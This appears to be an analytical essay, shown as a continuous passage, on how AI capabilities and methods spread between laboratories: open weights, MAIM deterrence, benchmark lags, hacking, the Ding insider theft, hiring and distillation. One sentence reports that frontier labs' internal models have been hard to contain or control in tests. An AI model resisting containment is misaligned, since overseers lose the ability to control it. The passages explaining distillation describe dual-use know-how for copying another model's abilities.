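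Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, told TIME that Zuckerberg admits the technology is easy to steal, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free." This is a strong reply because stealing a model takes a state time and effort, and usually only that state gets it. Publishing the model gives it to everyone immediately, including people who could never have stolen it. Zuckerberg's argument works only if theft is almost certain and quick, and the thieves are the main people worth keeping out.

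Meta now releases the weights of some models and sells access to others. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Zuckerberg had left himself room to stop open releases by saying that a big enough change in capabilities might make them unsafe. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported that Meta promised in August 2026 to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then the most advanced model it offered. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release on 15 October. Three days earlier, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) had introduced a stronger series, which customers use through Meta's own services. Meta seems to release a model's weights once it has a better model to sell. That policy makes more sense if Meta expects to keep the better model's weights to itself for at least a while.

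*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on the expectation that states can see into each other's projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI before he joined Meta. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has to fear that the rival will either dominate it or lose control of the system, so it has a reason to sabotage the project, first through covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those fail, by attacking data centres. If every state expects this response, none gains by bidding for dominance.

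MAIM requires much less information to leak than copying does. A spy who learns that a rival's AI now does most of its research can raise the alarm without knowing how the AI works. The scheme also conflicts with the strictest security, because rivals who can't spy on a project have to guess how far along it is and might attack on suspicion.

The things that are easiest to see may not be decisive. Satellites can show the size of a data centre, but not whether its owner has found an insight that makes each chip ten times as useful. If the last stage takes weeks, a rival has only weeks to notice, decide and act. The owner can also copy finished weights to other sites, where an attack on the original data centre won't reach them.

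Recent reporting supports the claim about visibility, at least in general terms. In November 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in tests. Foreign intelligence services can presumably learn what reporters can. It is much less clear whether they could tell when a decisive advance was close.

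### How many months behind

Researchers can't count the insights that have spread, so they measure how long followers take to match the leader's results. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index. It then measures how long a group of models, such as open-weight ones, takes to match a score after the first model reaches it. In October 2025 it found that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. In January 2026 it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The open-weight gap is probably smaller in part because that group includes models from American companies, especially Meta.

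The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the month it was released, and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas: cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning. Digital Today reported that V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. V4 Pro was the best Chinese model CAISI had tested, well ahead of one from Moonshot, so other Chinese developers were probably further behind. US and Chinese developers have released stronger models since.

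These figures don't show followers catching up. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argued that leads in AI don't last, and that countries therefore gain little by giving up safety rules for speed. Its main figure, from Stanford's AI Index, was a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The Index used a site where people vote for the better of two answers. A year later, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI found Chinese models losing ground. As an American agency, CAISI might be expected to favour American models, but Epoch's average is close to CAISI's.

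A percentage gap can also shrink while the lag in months stays the same. Once two models answer ordinary questions well, voters struggle to tell them apart, even if one can do much harder work.

### Why the lag is a poor measure of leaks

An eight-month lag says little about how long secrets last. Suppose every American insight reaches DeepSeek within a week. DeepSeek could still trail by eight months because it has fewer chips, and Liang said in 2024 that bans on advanced chips were his company's problem and that money never had been. Now suppose that no secret ever reaches it. The lag could be the same eight months if its researchers rediscover the important ideas and learn the rest from published papers. The lag would be a direct measure of leaks only if rivals had equal resources and discovered nothing for themselves. (Distillation and hiring can shorten it too, and each leaks something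 different.)

Benchmark scores can also make a follower seem closer to the leader than it is. Developers know the popular tests and can train for them. CAISI's private tests of DeepSeek's V4 Pro gave worse results than DeepSeek's technical report suggests. Meta found a related effect when it compared two of its models on the kinds of task it had trained them for and on unfamiliar kinds. Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than its score on familiar ones would predict, based on the trend for a smaller model, Muse Spark 1.3. Meta attributes this to Muse Wonder Full's larger and stronger base model. A follower with less compute might therefore build a model that matches the leader's on the usual tests but handles new problems less well.

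Unreleased models also distort the comparison. If the internal models Axios describes are four months ahead of the public ones (an invented figure), a rival eight months behind the public frontier is twelve months behind the internal one, unless the rival also has better models it hasn't released. Axios also reported that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If that happened, public comparisons would become nearly useless, and rivals would have no access to the best model's outputs.

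### A steady lag and a growing gap

Even a perfectly measured lag can mislead if progress speeds up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about seven months in its earlier work. If a rival trails by L months and the length doubles every T months, the leader can handle tasks longer by a factor of

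2^(L/T)

At the old rate of progress, the leader could handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as a rival six months behind could. At the new rate, the factor is about 3.2. METR found that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours, so a rival six months behind them would manage tasks of about eight and a half hours. To keep the factor at 1.8, the rival would have to cut its lag to about three months.

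Task length is only one measure, and a model that handles tasks three times as long is not necessarily three times as useful.

### What the pretraining records show

OpenAI and Anthropic recently published figures that come closer to showing what a laboratory knows. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gives probability p to each piece of text that actually comes next, the loss over N pieces is

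loss = −(1/N) × (sum of ln p over all N pieces)

Perplexity, the other common measure, is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always split its probability equally among ten possible continuations would have a perplexity of 10.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI released the record of its base models' loss on internal code they had not seen. METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from compute and data, would suggest a slowdown. OpenAI has therefore probably found one or more important insights, though a jump in compute or better data may explain part of the change.

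On 4 December Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's figures on the same measure. The two records still don't show that either company has an advance the other lacks. The same loss means different things on different text, and OpenAI's record depends on its private code. The average also changes with how each company divides text into pieces. Kaplan argued that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. A fair test would run models with known dates from both companies on the same text, which none of the models had seen before. If one company's loss dropped sharply and the other's took a year to follow, that would be good evidence that the first company had kept an insight secret.

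### Whether copying can keep up with AI research

All of these lags come from a period when people did most of the research and copying. Some people who expect a fast takeoff argue that AI will speed up research more than copying. Once AI does the research, a project might progress a hundred times faster, but a foreign engineer will still need months to take a product apart and work out how to build it. Spies may also learn less once the project needs few human researchers.

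The reply is that AI can speed up copying too. Imitators start with clues, such as the product itself and whatever its maker has published, so it is hard to see why AI should accelerate invention more than imitation. New products would also spread through the economy faster, which would expose those clues sooner. But even Liang, who thinks moats are temporary, expects AI to make progress non-linear by accelerating research. In the leaked transcript, he says the first purpose of DeepSeek's next model is to help build the one after it.

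The disagreement is mostly about what AI the copier has. Say that copying an advance takes d years at human speed, that AI makes the leader's research r times faster, and that the rival's AI makes copying k times faster. While the rival copies one advance, the leader makes

d × r/k

years of progress at the old human pace. With d at half a year and r at 100, a rival with no useful AI falls 50 years behind. If its AI speeds up copying 20 times, it falls two and a half years behind, and if k is also 100, the gap is the same half year as before.

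A rival whose AI is only weeks behind the leader's could use it to copy insights nearly as fast as the leader finds them, so its lag would stay short. A rival that starts a year behind, though, would have much weaker AI to copy with, and could fall further behind even if every insight leaked.

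## How methods and capabilities have reached rivals

Most public knowledge of leaks from AI companies comes from court cases, the companies' own accusations and a few news reports. It leaves out thefts that nobody noticed and thefts that companies noticed but kept quiet. One theft that a company had kept quiet became known only because two people told a reporter.

### Hacking

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024, and The Star also ran the story, as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The hacker took insights but not model weights, because they did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

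OpenAI told its staff about the hack in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. Its executives reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. No rival is known to have gained anything, though the hacker could have passed the stolen details on. Aschenbrenner, then an employee, afterwards wrote to OpenAI's board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign theft. OpenAI fired him in 2024. It said his security concerns were not the reason, but he called the dismissal political.

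OpenAI has since said more about protecting weights than insights. In May 2024 it proposed six security measures that focused particularly on weights, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists weights, training data and customer data as examples of what the company protects. The Financial Times described measures that also cover insights, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. Staff may work only on projects they are cleared for, and while OpenAI was developing its reasoning model o1, codenamed Strawberry, they could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. Even so, Reuters reported in July 2024, two months before the model's release, that Strawberry existed and was meant to improve reasoning.

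The newest restrictions are mainly meant to contain OpenAI's own models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger isolation of the company's research systems after a security incident involving the AI model host Hugging Face and early signs that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical hacking ability. These barriers should also hinder a thief. OpenAI said the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring the models added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running them. These are among the few public indications of what strict security costs a leading company.

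Weights have leaked too, but the known cases, such as Meta's LLaMA, involve files that the developer had already given to outsiders. In January 2024 somebody posted an older model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. No leading American company seems to have publicly reported losing weights that it kept on its own servers.

### An insider at Google

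The best-documented theft is by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. From May 2022 he spent about a year copying confidential files to a personal account. The files came to more than two thousand pages, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. They described Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The files are closer to insights than to model weights, but they are much longer than an idea that fits in a sentence.

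While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. There is no public sign that either company built one this way.

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 and later expanded the charges to seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. A jury convicted him on all fourteen in January 2026. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a year less a day in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution,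 as Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reported. Ding is appealing. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

Google had software meant to catch confidential files leaving the company. In the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, prosecutors alleged that Ding disguised the material well enough to get past it, and that a colleague used Ding's badge to make him appear to be at the office when he was in China. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If a feeble effort could go on for a year at one of the best-defended technology companies,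 the small number of known cases is weak evidence that theft is rare.

### Hiring

A company can gain the same kind of knowledge legally by hiring the people who have it. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta hired several OpenAI researchers that summer. In a memo announcing its new AI group, Zuckerberg credited one of them, Trapit Bansal, with pioneering reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the steps a model writes out before it answers. This method is the central idea behind OpenAI's o1 model. In January 2026 OpenAI in turn rehired two co-founders of Thinking Machines, a start-up led by its former technology chief.

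What the researchers told their new colleagues is not public. California has refused to enforce non-compete agreements since 1872, and since 2024 it has extended that refusal to agreements signed elsewhere. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing staff on paid leave for up to a year, by which time many of the insights they know will have lost much of their value.

In California, companies have to rely mainly on trade-secret law, as Elon Musk's company xAI did in two suits. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer who had planned to join OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential files. Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from working on generative AI for a competitor. In September, xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that it had recruited xAI staff to get source code and other secrets.

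Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026. She found that xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who left xAI for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI amended its complaint and lost again in June, when Lin held that asking new hires about their past work does not amount to encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reported. xAI cannot file the case again, according to Konduparty (2026). Lin ruled on xAI's allegations, so her decision doesn't establish whether any secrets reached OpenAI.

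The law protects a secret that an employee has memorized, but the company has to identify the secret and show that somebody took, disclosed or used it improperly. That is harder to prove for a remembered idea, which leaves no trace, than for a copied file, which usually leaves a log. An engineer who solves a problem the same way at a new company can also argue that they are using general skill, which employees may keep. Federal law forbids judges to restrict someone's new job merely because of what they know, and California courts reject the argument that a person in a similar job will inevitably reveal secrets. Courts therefore give very little protection to an insight that fits into a sentence, although a weights file is easy to protect.

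### How distillation copies an ability

In distillation, a rival writes a large set of questions, collects the leading model's answers, throws out the bad ones and trains its own model on the rest. It does not need a thief or a new employee to do this. As in pretraining, the rival adjusts its model's weights to lower the loss on predicting text, but the text is now the leading model's answers.

A rival that trains its model on a leading model's answers can reproduce an ability without learning how the leader created it. Say the leader's model learned to solve hard mathematics problems over millions of attempts. The rival sees the finished solutions but not the failed attempts, the reward system, the training data or the architecture. It doesn't need them, much as a student can learn from a textbook without knowing how anyone found the proofs. A company can therefore keep all of these details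 secret and still lose its lead in the abilities it sells.

*DeepSeek-R1*, the January 2025 paper that introduced DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, compared two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. After large-scale reinforcement learning, the model solved 47% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. After training instead on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1's help, it solved 72.6%. At that size, copying a stronger model worked much better than applying the method that had made it strong. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, got strong results in mathematics with only 1,000 worked examples from a Google model.

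Copying has limits. The rival needs a good model to start with, and it learns only what its questions draw out. In DeepSeek's test, R1 scored 79.8%, so the copy was still behind the original. The rival also has to copy again whenever the leader improves. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new version of Anthropic's Claude within a day of its release, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the American think tank SCSP. A rival also can't learn how to make the next advance from answers alone.

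A leading developer can withhold the most useful training material by hiding its model's reasoning. Rivals can still learn from the model's final answers, or use it to grade their own models' attempts. Anthropic has said that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader.

### The accusations against Chinese companies

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, called the evidence substantial, but neither he nor OpenAI published it. The Decoder reported that DeepSeek did not comment.

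In 2026, Anthropic attributed at least 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, all through some 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Nobody has independently verified these counts, which SCSP collected. They cover different periods and only Anthropic's models, but if they are roughly right, DeepSeek was responsible for about 0.3% of the total. Even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are 150 times the 1,000 examples in *s1*, and Alibaba's count is 36 times the number of examples that DeepSeek used for its smaller models.

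In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's cyber-defence agency, made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They said distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had said that the figure covered only the final training run of its V3 model, not earlier research and experiments.

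The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core of the strategy. Scale is good evidence that the companies found distillation useful, but it doesn't show how well their models would have done without it. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark scores can't be used to separate the effects of copying from those of the companies' own engineering. On SCSP's reading of Epoch's index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models grew from about 3 points in January 2025 to about 9 that November, so distillation did not close the gap by itself.

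The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. At least eight of the twelve models came out later, starting with Claude 3.7 in February 2025. Three of them, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September, after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released during 2025. But they date R1 to early 2025 themselves, and a model released afterwards cannot have helped to train it. The list also leaves out o1, the model whose reasoning R1 most resembles.

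The main claim against Moonshot is that it used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. That claim does not have this problem, but the agencies' list for Moonshot also includes one model, gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published under a licence that lets anyone build on it.

China's foreign ministry rejected the US advisory on distillation as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). Beijing also threatened countermeasures if the US tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). The Chinese companies have said little in public, and DeepSeek's most specific denial, made to the journal *Nature*, concerns only its R1 model.

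Stopping distillation is difficult because a distiller's questions can look like a customer's. The agencies describe intermediaries that hide who is asking, and Martindale notes that rivals can also buy conversations from third parties. Researchers also found a security flaw in OpenAI's handling of reasoning that might have made distillation cheaper, according to Townsend (2026) in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*. The agencies want companies to look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The last measure would give worse answers to honest customers suspected by mistake.

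### The American government's position on espionage

The Biden and Trump administrations have both treated theft from AI companies as a matter of national security. In October 2024 President Biden made foreign operations against the American AI industry a top-tier intelligence priority and told agencies to warn developers of threats. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told agencies to help companies protect themselves against hackers and insiders. The government has been less consistent about model weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule to control exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May it announced it would withdraw the rule.

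Security experts still think deterrence is lacking. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society ranked possible improvements. Their top choice was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security, though a deterrence strategy would not obviously bring those companies business.

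### Did DeepSeek copy o1 or work it out?

DeepSeek's R1 is the best test of how long a method stays secret. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and showed users only a summary of its reasoning, giving competitive advantage as one reason. But it announced that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, and that results improved with more of this training and more time spent on each answer. Rivals therefore knew which approach to try, but not how to carry it out. DeepSeek released its own preview within ten weeks. On 20 January 2025, four months after o1, it published R1's weights and a working training method.

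The central step is simple. DeepSeek gave its V3 base model problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and coding, and had it attempt each one several times. Each attempt i earned a reward r_i, chiefly for a correct answer. The training then made an attempt more or less likely according to its score relative to the group:

score of attempt i = (r_i − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

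Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Over many problems, the model learned to write longer reasoning and check its own work. Its success rate on the mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, even though it had no worked examples of reasoning to imitate. The reasoning of this version, called R1-Zero, was hard to read, so for R1 the researchers first trained the base model on thousands of readable examples and then used more reinforcement learning.

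Several facts suggest that DeepSeek worked out the method itself. It had published this way of scoring attempts in February 2024, seven months before o1. Its researchers also described two more complicated approaches that had failed, which they could have skipped if they had known OpenAI's recipe. DeepSeek probably did not get the method by recruiting from American companies, since Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of its researchers had never left China to study or work. Other groups soon got the method to work on small models, so it does not require access to o1's hidden reasoning.

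Nature published a peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's R1 paper in September 2025. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It also reported that reinforcement learning had greatly improved an Alibaba model's mathematical ability. That model came out before OpenAI's o1, so it cannot have picked up o1's reasoning from the web.

The case that DeepSeek copied from OpenAI is stronger for its base model, V3. The training method needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes, because if every attempt at a problem scores zero, the model learns nothing. DeepSeek acknowledged that V3's training data included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models, though it said it had not added them deliberately. Those pages could explain why V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT. In the January paper, the researchers also said they had collected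 some of the readable starting examples by prompting unnamed models. The reviewers could question DeepSeek but had no way to audit all its training data, and OpenAI has not published its evidence.

DeepSeek probably worked out the insight with help from OpenAI's announcement, and some of V3's ordinary ability probably came from OpenAI's outputs, whether or not DeepSeek intended this. Hiding o1's reasoning probably slowed DeepSeek down, but it kept the method from rivals for four months at most. OpenAI might have kept the method secret longer by not releasing o1, though DeepSeek already had the scoring method and may have been close to finding the rest.
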